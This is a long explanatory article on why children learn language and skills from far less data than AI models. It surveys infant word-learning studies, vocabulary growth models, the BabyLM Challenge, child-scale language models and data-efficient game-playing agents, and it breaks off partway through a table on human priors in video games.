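Xu and Tenenbaum found this pattern in three- and four-year-olds. After seeing one Dalmatian with a new name, the children often extended the name to other dogs. After seeing three, they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians. In another experiment, the researchers let some children choose the second and third examples themselves. These children didn't narrow the meaning in the same way, which makes sense because a child who doesn't know a word can't choose examples to show what it means.

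In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues challenged the finding. In their experiments with adults, the effect disappeared when the examples came one after another instead of side by side. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank then ran 12 experiments with 600 participants and concluded that the timing made little difference and that the order of the trials explained the conflicting results.

The account explains how three examples can be enough, but only for a learner who already has a short list of possible meanings and some sense of how many things each one covers. Xu and Tenenbaum built their list from adults' judgements of how similar objects were. A baby who has never sorted animals into kinds has no such list, and the formula doesn't explain how a child acquires one.

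### Choosing what to learn from

Children also learn a lot from few examples because they seek out informative ones. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds events that seemed to break the laws of physics. In one, a toy rolled down a ramp behind a screen and appeared to pass through a solid wall. They then showed the infants that the toy made a particular sound. Infants who had seen the seemingly impossible event learned to link the toy with the sound, while those who had seen the wall stop the toy showed no sign of learning this.

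The infants also preferred to explore a toy that had surprised them, and they handled it in ways that suited the surprise. They tended to bang a toy that had seemed to go through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float in the air. Language models also learn more from surprises, since a token that the model gave a low probability usually changes the weights more. But a model in pretraining can't look for text that would explain the surprise.

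Older children explore when they don't know what caused something. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz gave preschoolers a box with two levers and two puppets that popped up. Some children saw each lever work separately, so they knew which lever raised which puppet. Others only saw someone press both levers at once. When the experimenters brought out a new toy, the first group mostly turned to it, while the second kept playing with the box.

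Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, has studied how children infer causes from a few observations. She and her colleagues used a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, which they called blickets, are on top of it. In a 2001 experiment, three- and four-year-olds watched one of two demonstrations:

| | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Sets off the box alone | Does nothing alone, but the box goes off twice with A and B together |
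| Second demonstration | Sets off the box alone, three times out of three | Sets off the box alone, two times out of three |

In both demonstrations, the box played music on two of the three occasions when B was on it. A child who only counted how often B and the music went together would judge B the same way in both. From just a few trials, most children concluded that B was a blicket in the second demonstration but not in the first, where A could explain the music whenever it played with B on the box.

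Children sometimes learn from a few examples better than adults do. In a 2014 study by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues, a box turned on only when two particular blocks were on it together. Four- and five-year-olds learned this rule more readily than university students did. The students tended to assume that each block either worked on its own or didn't, which is usually a good assumption about causes but was wrong here. A learner with less experience can need fewer examples when that experience would be misleading.

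### Learning from other people

Other people often make a word's meaning much easier to guess. *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011) lists experiments in which adults helped children learn a new word by pointing at the object, looking at it or leaving it as the only thing in sight. In those by Dare Baldwin, an adult looked at one toy and named it while the infant was looking at another. By about 18 months, infants checked where the adult was looking and connected the name to that toy. A learner who linked each word to whatever was in view would have got it wrong.

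Whether a baby learns can also depend on another person being present. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues reported in 2003 that nine-month-old American babies could still distinguish certain Mandarin sounds after 12 play sessions with Mandarin speakers. Babies who received the same material on video or as sound recordings did no better than babies who had heard no Mandarin. The live and recorded sessions contained about the same amount of speech, so counting words would not reveal the difference.

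Responses have to come at the right moment. Aslin and Saffran note that parents rarely correct a child's grammar, but prompt responses to babbling can shape the sounds a baby makes. In an experiment by Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade, some mothers spoke to their babies immediately after the babies babbled. Others said similar things at times unrelated to the babbling. Only the babies in the first group changed their babbling to resemble the sound patterns of their mothers' speech.

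Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, records these exchanges in detail. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes Yu's laboratory, an apartment with nearly 30 cameras in its walls and ceiling. Parents and children wear head-mounted eye trackers, with one camera on each eye and a third facing outwards. Yu first tried this on his own children and found that they often couldn't see what he was pointing at.

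In a recent study, Yu's group recorded parents and toddlers reading a picture book together. The children's own pointing did more than their parents' pointing to focus attention and reduce uncertainty about what a word meant. Toddlers learned a word more efficiently when they had directed attention to the picture themselves than when they had followed a parent. Yu concludes that children create some of the information they learn from. They may also point at pictures that already interest them and learn those words better for that reason. Yu also found that many autistic children look less at their parents' faces but still share attention with them by following their hands.

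*Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these findings in a framework for future theories of how children learn language. Its main themes are a brain that is ready for language, active learning, an environment that engages several senses, and development that keeps changing how the child learns. For example, a baby who learns to crawl can reach new toys and hear their names while holding them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the researchers think children have an advantage over AI mainly because of how they learn, not how much information they receive.

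The framework brings together existing evidence but does not measure how much each ingredient contributes. Some ingredients may be replaceable, since people born blind acquire language without one of the senses the framework emphasizes, and children in some communities learn much of their language from other children instead of from attentive parents. The framework also does not show how much of the data gap would close if an AI model could point, crawl and get a reply.

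### Do children become better learners as they grow?

Babies learn their first words slowly, at about three a week according to *Fast mapping of multiple words* (Wilkinson and Diamond, 2003), while preschoolers seem to learn many every day. This speed-up could happen even if children never got better at learning. Imagine that each word is a bucket that gains a drop every time a child hears the word, and that the child learns the word when the bucket is full. If many buckets have been filling steadily since birth, many may fill up at around the same age.

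Frank tested whether the drops get bigger as children grow. His study, the source of the estimate that doubling a child's age multiplies the odds of saying a word by at least 1,500, drew on five sets of vocabulary checklists. Three covered American children (639, 152 and 162 of them), one covered 792 Norwegian children and one covered 96 Japanese children. The children were between 8 and 36 months old, and their parents had filled in a checklist at least three times. Frank's model gives the odds that a particular child says a particular word:

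ln(odds) = child's efficiency + κ × ln(age in months ÷ 18) + constant − difficulty of the word

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the constant is the number of hours a child is awake each month. The exponent κ describes acceleration: the drops stay the same size if κ is 1 and grow if it is greater than 1.

Suppose a child has an even chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. With a κ of 1, the chance would rise to 53% at 20 months and 57% at 24 months. With a κ of 11.5, the estimate for the largest American group, it would rise to 77% and then 96%. Frank estimates that κ is above 1 for 99.5% of children.

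Frank also tested whether acceleration helps to predict vocabularies that weren't used to fit the model. For 371 Norwegian children with at least six checklists each, he predicted the last checklist from earlier ones. When he used five earlier checklists, the model with acceleration predicted better than the model without it for 92% of the children. The faster growth doesn't seem to come from hearing more speech, because recordings from four other studies showed no clear change with age in how much adults said per hour.

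The GPT-2 models he trained for comparison had 124 million parameters. He trained ten models on each of 18 amounts of text, the smallest of which was half a million words. The typical exponent for a word in these models was about 1.2. The same curve-fitting method gave typical exponents between 6 and 10 for the children's data, before correcting for the flattening of the curves caused by averaging over children.

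But the exponents don't prove that later encounters with a word count for more. Suppose a child begins to say a word after 40 useful encounters, which occur at random but at a steady average rate. If the child has about an even chance of having reached 40 by 18 months, the chance rises to about 77% at 20 months and 97% at 24 months. This is almost the same curve as a κ of 11.5 produces, even though every encounter counts equally. A threshold for speaking can therefore look like acceleration. GPT-2 has no such threshold in Frank's comparison, because he measured the gradual change in the probability it gave to each word.

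Frank's second kind of evidence is that children appear to need fewer exposures for words they learn later. He estimates that an average child hears about 561,000 words a month. At that rate, a word that makes up one in every 2,000 would have reached the child about 4,500 times by 16 months, while a word that makes up one in every 100,000 would have reached the child fewer than 170 times by 30 months. In Frank's data, the number of exposures before a typical child says a word falls steeply with age for nouns, verbs and other kinds of words. A model without acceleration predicts a much shallower decline, and it predicts that children would not learn some of the words on the checklists until they were 21 years old.

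This evidence also has a weakness, because the checklists consist of words that toddlers commonly say. A rare word gets onto them only if children can learn it from relatively few exposures, so rare words that take thousands are missing. The teaching experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose the words and counted the examples. Children in Rice's study needed dozens of trials to learn a first colour word, and toddlers in Smith's learned to extend new names only after hundreds of namings. These experiments support the idea that children get better at learning, but they don't confirm the size of Frank's exponents.

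Frank acknowledges that his evidence is observational and that parents' reports partly reflect how well a child can speak. A toddler may understand "book" long before saying it, so counting the thousands of exposures before a first use overstates how many it takes to learn the meaning.

Frank suggests that children may learn words faster as their memory improves, as they process speech more quickly, and as they use the language they already know. For example, a child can use the word "red" to work out what "chromium" means. In earlier simulations, however, Chris Mitchell and Bob McMurray found that letting known words help with new ones changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not by itself make it accelerate. Learning a general rule, such as the shape bias, may have a different effect from learning one more word.

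Children can learn from a handful of examples, but mostly once they already know a good deal. The preschooler in Frank's example, who picks up "ibex" at the zoo, is older than any child in his data. He estimates that the average child has heard about 20 million words by 36 months. The child has learned from them what animals are, that each kind has a name and that an adult who points at a cage is probably naming what is inside.

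## What do AI models learn when they are given only a child's data?

Researchers can remove the data gap by training a language model from random weights on only as many words as a child hears, then testing what it has learned. If the model has learned some part of grammar, a learner can acquire that part from words alone, with no inborn grammar, no senses and nobody to talk to. Failures are harder to interpret, because the model lacks all of these things at once and also learns by a different method from a child. To narrow down the cause, researchers may keep the text the same and vary the model, or keep the model the same and vary the text, an approach known as controlled rearing.

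### The poverty of the stimulus

Many of these experiments bear on the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 1965. The sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex set of rules. Chomsky concluded that children can't learn these rules from statistics alone and must be born with constraints that rule out most grammars in advance. Linguists call these constraints Universal Grammar. They would be a prior that applies only to language.

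English questions are a standard example. Two rules could explain how "Mary does like her bike" becomes "Does Mary like her bike?" One moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results only for more complicated sentences, such as "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike." Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Arguments of this kind usually concern constructions that children rarely hear, so a child seems to have little evidence for choosing the right rule.

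In 2023 Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach, since they learn grammar without any built-in rules for it. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, reply that this doesn't follow. Large models show that a general-purpose learner can acquire grammar from an enormous amount of text, but Chomsky's argument is about learners who have little data, so only a model limited to a child's data could refute it.

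### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Researchers mostly test such models with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike." A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its successive words. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

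Suppose a model gives "likes" a probability of 0.4% after "Mary" and "like" a probability of 0.1%, and gives the remaining words the same probabilities in both sentences. The correct sentence is then four times as probable, so the model passes. It would also pass with 0.4% against 0.39%, because the score depends only on which sentence is more probable.

The best-known set of pairs, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs covering 12 kinds of grammatical phenomena. A model that guesses scores 50%. Twenty paid participants each judged 335 pairs. Individuals agreed with the intended answer roughly 90% of the time, and their combined judgements agreed with it 96% of the time.

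Comparing a correct sentence with a faulty one is useful, though some linguists object that people can tell a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version beside it. The probability of a sentence depends mainly on what it means, so a correct sentence about an unusual subject can easily be less probable than a faulty one about an everyday subject. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning largely removes this problem.

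### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. The main track, called Strict, allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. Based on Frank's estimate of 561,000 words a month, an average child has heard 10 million words by about 18 months of age.

Competitors can choose their own text or use a collection from the organizers. The larger collection for 2026 includes 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Most of the rest is conversation between adults. The organizers had to remove hateful and sexualized material. Their collection was meant to be child-friendly, but such material was more common in it than in the training text of some larger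 models.

The first two competitions didn't limit how many times a model could go through its text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training computation and results. Since 2025, models have been allowed the equivalent of ten passes, which in the Strict track is a billion words including repeats. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the limit was added because no child hears everything hundreds of times and because unlimited passes favoured well-funded teams.

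The most successful model so far is GPT-BERT, which won both tracks in 2024. GPT models predict the next word, while BERT models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT learns to do both. Hiding words likely helps in part because each pass through the data can hide different ones, so the model gets a new exercise from the same sentence.

In 2025 the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge entered GPT-BERT as a baseline for others to beat, and nobody in the Strict track beat it. The track's winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, while the best version of GPT-BERT reached 63.0, according to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. In the Strict-Small track, the winner hid the words that the model was worst at predicting, and beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3.

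Ideas borrowed from childhood have helped less than changes to the network or the training task. The most popular idea is to train on simple text before harder text, as schools do. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* notes that this rarely helped in the first two competitions. One exception was a model trained first to fill in nouns and verbs and only later other kinds of words. Ordering text by how much it affects the model's predictions also worked well in 2025, but a child's experience isn't ordered that way.

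Training models through conversation has also been disappointing. In 2025 the organizers added a track in which a small model could learn by interacting with a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story, and a version of Meta's Llama graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The grades served as rewards for reinforcement learning.

The winning interaction entry had an overall average of 37.6, barely above its own baseline of 37.3. It scored higher than the two Strict track winners, which had 36.6 and 35.5, so Choshen and colleagues are a little harsh in stating that no interaction entry outperformed the models in that track. But an additional Strict model from a workshop paper reached 39.0 and GPT-BERT reached 43.5, both by learning from text alone.

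Only four teams entered the track, so its results provide little evidence about whether conversation helps children. Grading a story is also very different from a parent naming the toy a toddler is holding. The experiments with babies in the previous section suggest that the timing of a response matters, and a grade given after the whole text can't reproduce that timing.

### The 2026 competition

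The 2026 competition added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. It also dropped the separate tracks for interaction and pictures, though competitors could still use both. On 8 September, an autonomous AI research system, Qiushi Engine, led the public Strict-Small leaderboard, which does not determine the workshop's awards.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system reviewed the literature, devised methods and ran the experiments. The system restated some of the training text more compactly to make room for other material. It also made some exercises harder to solve with superficial clues. Suppose a passage says someone moved a key from a drawer to a box. A model asked where the key is may answer "drawer" just because "key" and "drawer" often occur together. The system hid more of the nearby words, so the model had to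 use information from elsewhere in the passage.

The resulting model averaged 42.25 across nine tests, compared with 42.02 for the system's earlier model and 41.80 for the best model from another team. These differences are small, and the scores on individual tests are more revealing. The ten leading models scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, but between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5%.

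*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard for the larger track was 80.75% in early May. It also reports that a model trained only on French text scored 86% on a similar test of Quebec French.

### How much grammar can a model learn?

Bazin and colleagues compared the results of nine studies. GPT-2 scored 66% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 75% after 100 million. GPT-BERT reached 86% with 100 million words, close to the 90% an individual person scores. But no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently performed at a human level on any test of syntax. Models improved most within the first 10 million words, and those that did badly on a construction at that point usually still did badly after more training text.

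Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the models in the 2025 competition did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on far more text. Their scores on this test therefore hardly reflect the difference in data. Common constructions occur often enough in 100 million words for a good method to learn them.

Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that supporters of Universal Grammar emphasize. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* tested GPT-2 on sentence pairs chosen to cover these constructions. GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words and 69% after 50 million, and it barely exceeded chance on the pairs that tested question formation.

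In an earlier experiment, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words from recorded conversations with children. They then trained the networks to turn statements into questions, using only sentences for which moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same question as the correct rule, which is to move the main clause's auxiliary. On sentences for which the two rules give different questions, one network followed the correct rule 26% of the time and the other 15%. The networks had mostly learned to move the first auxiliary, the mistake Chomsky's argument predicts for a learner without the right constraints.

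The same networks also struggled with questions such as "Which article did you file without reading?", in which "which article" is the object of both verbs. They correctly chose such questions over versions like "Which article did you file the report without reading?" in 31% and 49% of pairs. *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined simpler questions of this type and found that GPT-2 models partly learned them but often failed to apply what they had learned to related constructions.

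These results weaken the claim that language models have refuted Chomsky, but they don't show that he was right. As Bazin and colleagues point out, the failure of current models doesn't prove that innate grammar is necessary. A better general-purpose algorithm might succeed without it. The networks also lacked any understanding of what a question is for, while a child who asks one wants something and can tell whether the listener has understood.

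Models of this size also lack abilities unrelated to syntax. Workshop research described by Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognizing when a speaker breaks the usual expectations of conversation, such as being relevant. Models made no progress at forming the past tense of made-up verbs during the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then began to improve.

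Child-scale models have not developed robust in-context learning, the closest thing a language model has to a preschooler's quick learning of "ibex". Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the circuits needed for in-context learning develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is at least 19 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. Current models apparently need far more data than a child receives before they can learn quickly from a few examples.

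### Is the comparison with children fair?

Bazin and colleagues object that even ten passes give a model an unrealistic amount of practice, because it goes through a billion words in total while a child hears each remark once. The organizers argued in 2024 that people remember what they hear and can go on learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organizers gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way. The limit of ten passes is a compromise. The organizers have not restricted computation directly, partly because they doubt that the competing models use more of it than a child's brain does.

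Much of the text is also unlike what a toddler hears. In 2024 the winning team replaced two thirds of the official collection with educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by an AI model. Only about 19% of its training text was transcribed speech. The 2025 Strict-Small winner used no speech directed at children.

The organizers have made their own collection more realistic by raising the share of child-oriented material from 39% in the first competition to 70% in the second, according to *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025). That paper also presents similar collections for 45 languages, though only nine contain the equivalent of 100 million English words. These collections include books and films because children learn from them as well as from conversation.

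Training on text closer to what children hear doesn't reliably make models better at grammar. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either conversation with children or Wikipedia scored 61% on the BLiMP grammar test. On the rarer constructions, however, training on 10 million words from a collection made largely of speech gave a score of 65%, against 49% for Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues would expect a good model of a child to benefit from the kind of language children hear, so they take the lack of a consistent pattern as a sign that models and children learn differently.

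This argument is weaker for speech directed at children than for speech in general. Bazin and colleagues themselves cite research on the Tsimane people of Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech directed at them. If children can learn without much of it, a model that does about as well with or without it isn't clearly different from them. But young children everywhere learn from speech, not encyclopedias, so the mixed results for speech are still puzzling.

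When a reviewer asked whether it was fair to compare the models with adults, Bazin and colleagues cited studies in which five-year-olds processed syntax much as adults do. They estimate that a five-year-old has heard about 50 million words. The total calculated from Frank's monthly average is only 34 million, which would make the children's achievement more impressive.

The models with the best scores are among the least similar to a human speaker. Models that fill in hidden words can use what comes later in the sentence, and they aren't designed to produce speech. GPT-2, which processes a sentence from beginning to end, scores 11 points lower than GPT-BERT when trained on the same number of words. How much a model differs from a speaker matters to anyone who wants to explain how children learn, but not to an engineer who only wants a method that needs less data.

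### Training on what particular children heard

Other researchers avoid unrealistic text by using recordings from real homes. BabyView, the collection of video from cameras on children's heads, includes transcripts of the speech around them. *Baby Scale* used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, about 2.8 million tokens in total. It trained one model on each family's speech and others on combinations of families.

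The table shows the results for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Guessing would score 50% on each test. The concept test checks, for example, whether a model can infer that a newly named kind of animal has the properties of animals in general.

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Concepts | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, on average | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
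| The family with the most speech | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The researchers removed test questions containing any word that didn't occur in the transcripts, so unfamiliar words don't explain the poor results. The models had learned almost nothing about the world that the words describe. The researchers suggest that conversations at home may contain too little information about the world. Parents have little reason to tell a toddler that a dropped cup falls, since the toddler can see it happen.

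Models trained on TinyDialogues, a set of GPT-4-generated conversations between children and adults, improved steadily on all four of the study's tests as the text grew from 10 million to 200 million words. Real speech may be less varied than these conversations. But the families' transcripts also contain only about four months' worth of the speech an average child hears, by Frank's estimate, so they are too small to show what a model would learn from a whole childhood at home.

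The families' models also did not explain which words children learn first. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to words with the ages at which the children began to say them. A simpler calculation based on word frequency predicted these ages better.

In October 2026, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* examined how much individual homes differ. Feng and Frank trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes, then tested how well each model predicted new speech from every home. A model predicted speech from its own child's home better by 0.77 bits per word, which means it gave each word about 1.7 times the probability. The advantage was still 0.46 bits when the new speech came from 6 to 12 months later.

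Words that never appeared in a model's training data made up 6% of the test but accounted for 95% of this advantage. They included names, household terms and transcription errors. The pattern was much the same for a program that only counts sequences of up to five words. This program predicted new speech better than GPT-2 small until GPT-2 had between 800,000 and 1.6 million words of training data, or somewhat fewer when the researchers tuned its training.

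What the models learned about grammar varied much less from home to home. When Feng and Frank kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from up to 18 children, the models became better at predicting speech from all the homes together, but their grammar scores did not clearly change. This fits the fact that children in different families learn different names and favourite words but end up with much the same grammar. However, models trained on so little text learned hardly any grammar, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

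Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, came much closer to capturing a whole early childhood. They recorded 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day during a child's first 1,000 days. The recordings yielded between 6 and 27 million words for each of the eight children analysed so far. They then trained a separate model for each child, presenting the speech day by day in the order the child heard it.

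These models learned from sound instead of text. One part sorted the sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times. The models learned to distinguish nearly all of the 39 speech sounds of English within about 15 months' worth of recordings. The timing of their vocabulary milestones differed from the children's by an average of 22 days.

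This match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers adjusted each model's learning rate and other settings to fit the child and replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech generated from the transcripts. A model that can predict the sounds of "cup" hasn't learned what a cup is, but the parents' checklists recorded which words a child understood.

The researchers also tested how much a model learned when they withheld some of the speech a child heard. One child, whom they call Coral, heard roughly 10 million words a year. By 24 months, her model had learned none of the 649 words on the checklist if it received only a tenth of each day's speech, and 80 if it received 30%. Even with all the speech, it learned few words unless the researchers replayed earlier speech at the end of each day. It needed the equivalent of 25 to 30 days' speech each day, or about 250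 to 300 million words a year.

The researchers compare this replay to how the brain is thought to strengthen memories during sleep. If children do something similar, repeated passes over the same data are less unrealistic than Bazin and colleagues suggest. But the experiment shows only that this model needed replay, and a child may need much less. Either way, a model can need little new data but many passes over it.

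### Learning from a camera on a child's head

Text leaves out what a child sees while someone is talking. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, together with transcripts of what people said. LeCun estimates that young children are awake for about 4,000 hours a year, so the video covered about 1.5% of a waking year.

The model used a method called contrastive learning. One network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for spoken words. Training makes the two lists more alike if they come from the same moment and less alike if they don't. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the numbers for the word and for pictures of balls become similar. In this way, the model learned to match words with the objects they name, without any built-in knowledge about how words work. This was evidence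 that a general method can learn some word meanings from one child's experience. It did not show that the method can learn verbs, grammar or conversation equally well.

BabyView has since made larger experiments possible. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a version with 863 hours of video from 31 children between 6 and 30 months old, which is only about 5% of the time one child is awake over four years. The researchers used it to train two kinds of model, one that matches pictures with words and one that generates text about pictures. They also designed new tests, because earlier tests often included words that rarely occur in a child's home.

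A model can learn from such video only if people talk about what the child is looking at. A parent who says "we'll go to the park after lunch" gives a contrastive model a misleading example, because the picture probably shows neither a park nor lunch. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) uses AI models to measure how well the words match what the child sees. Children can choose where to look and follow another person's gaze, but a model trained on recordings can't.

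Some researchers train world models on video to predict what will happen next. This might teach a model the physical common sense missing from the families' transcripts. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) argues that such models learn efficiently by the standards of child development. "Zero-shot" means they can attempt a task without training on it.

Pictures have not yet helped models learn language in the BabyLM Challenge. No entry that combined text and pictures beat the baselines in 2024 or 2025. The only such entry in 2025 averaged 49.0 on the language tasks, compared with 54.7 and 55.8 for the baselines. A model in a separate workshop paper did beat the baselines, and the paper suggests that the format in which the organizers supplied the pictures had held other teams back. The pictures were captioned images rather than scenes from a child's day,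 so the competition hardly tested whether a child's view would help. People born blind also become fluent, so vision can't be the only thing these models lack.

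## How fast do people and AI systems learn a new game or skill?

Video games are useful for comparing learning speeds because people and machines can play the same game for the same score. People usually play an unfamiliar Atari game competently after a few minutes, according to *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind's 2015 neural networks, which made Atari a famous test of AI, practised each game for about 38 days of playing time. Researchers still run tests of this length. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gave its game-playing agents 200 million frames of each game.

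### Two hours of Atari

A stricter test, Atari 100k, covers 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each. The agent repeats every action for four frames, which makes 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains. The human player who set the reference scores practised under the same limit, according to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026). To compare different games, researchers put every result on one scale:

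normalized score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score).

An agent that plays no better than chance gets 0%, and one that matches the human gets 100%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, reported an average of 243% and a median of 129%. Their agent beat the human in 15 of the 26 games, but its results varied enormously:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
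|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 31 | 400 |
| Pong | −21 | 15 | 21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |

The average is high partly because of a few games like Breakout, where the agent's normalized score is almost 1,400%. In Private Eye, its score is 0.1%. The player is a detective who has to find clues and return stolen goods, so an agent that acts at random rarely earns any points it could learn from.

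*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder in July 2025, and no later agent appears to have overtaken it across all 26 games. The best agent in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), published in November, scored higher than EfficientZero V2 in Amidar (292 against 185) but lower in Alien (1,205 against 1,558). The human scored 1,720 in Amidar and about 7,100 in Alien. *Mixture-of-World Models* made a different kind of progress by training a single model to play all 26 games. It averaged 110%, nearly as good as an earlier method that needed a separate model for each game.

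### Practising inside a world model

EfficientZero V2 learns more from two hours of play by building a world model. It uses real play to find out how the game behaves, then does most of its trial and error inside the model. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) compares this to human imagination.

The agent consists mainly of four neural networks. One turns the picture on the screen into a list of numbers that describes the state of the game. Another predicts how an action will change that state and what reward will follow. A third suggests actions, and a fourth estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a given state. Before each move, the agent follows several possible actions a few steps into the future and calculates

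value of a path = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴV

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the predicted rewards, V is the estimated value of the state at the end of the path, H is the number of steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent looks two steps ahead. If it moves left, the model predicts no reward at first, then 10 points, then a state worth 20. That path is worth 0 + 9 + 16.2 = 25.2. If it moves right, the model predicts 5 points at once, then nothing, then a state worth 10. That path is worth 5 + 0 + 8.1 = 13.1, so the agent moves left. It then trains the third and fourth networks to produce the same results without the search. It also re-evaluates its old games with the latest version of the model, so it can learn from the same real move many times.

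This only works if the model's predictions are accurate, and small errors add up over a long path. Early in training, when the model is still poor, Wang and colleagues therefore rely more on the rewards the agent actually received. A world model also can't predict a kind of reward the agent has never come across, which probably explains much of the failure in Private Eye.

The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, train in a similar way but don't search before each move. The agent practises on imagined sequences and learns to choose actions that turn out well in them. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 became the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. This requires gathering materials and making a series of tools in the right order. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond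 within 100 million steps, or 58 days of play at Minecraft's 20 steps a second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, but that doesn't include the time they spent learning the game.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, never practised in the real game. It learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then trained inside the model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way and that it far outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that used 100 times as much data. The model could learn most of what it needed with the players' key presses included for only 100 of those hours. Still, the recordings amount to more than 100 days of continuous play by people who already knew the game.

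Machines have also passed the human score in Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft. The agent in Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, earned 70% of the possible reward, compared with 65% for people and 53% for DreamerV3. It needed a million steps to learn this, which is almost six days of continuous play for someone pressing two keys a second.

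World models therefore greatly narrow the gap between how much real play people and machines need, at least in some games. This doesn't show that machines with world models learn more like people. Byrnes's objection to leaving out AlphaZero's games against itself applies here too, because an agent that has played two hours of Breakout may have imagined many more hours of play.

### Hiding what people know

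People start a new game with a lot of relevant knowledge. They expect ladders to be climbable, keys to open doors and spikes to hurt. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by changing a game so that players could no longer use it.

In one experiment, 40 people played a small game in which a robot climbs past enemies to reach a princess. Without being told the goal, they finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key presses. Another 40 people played the same game with graphics that made it hard to tell what anything was, and they needed two minutes and about 6,500 key presses. A reinforcement learning agent that earned extra reward for encountering surprising situations took about 4 million actions in either version.

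For the main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player had to fetch a key and take it to a door. They made versions with different graphics or controls but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
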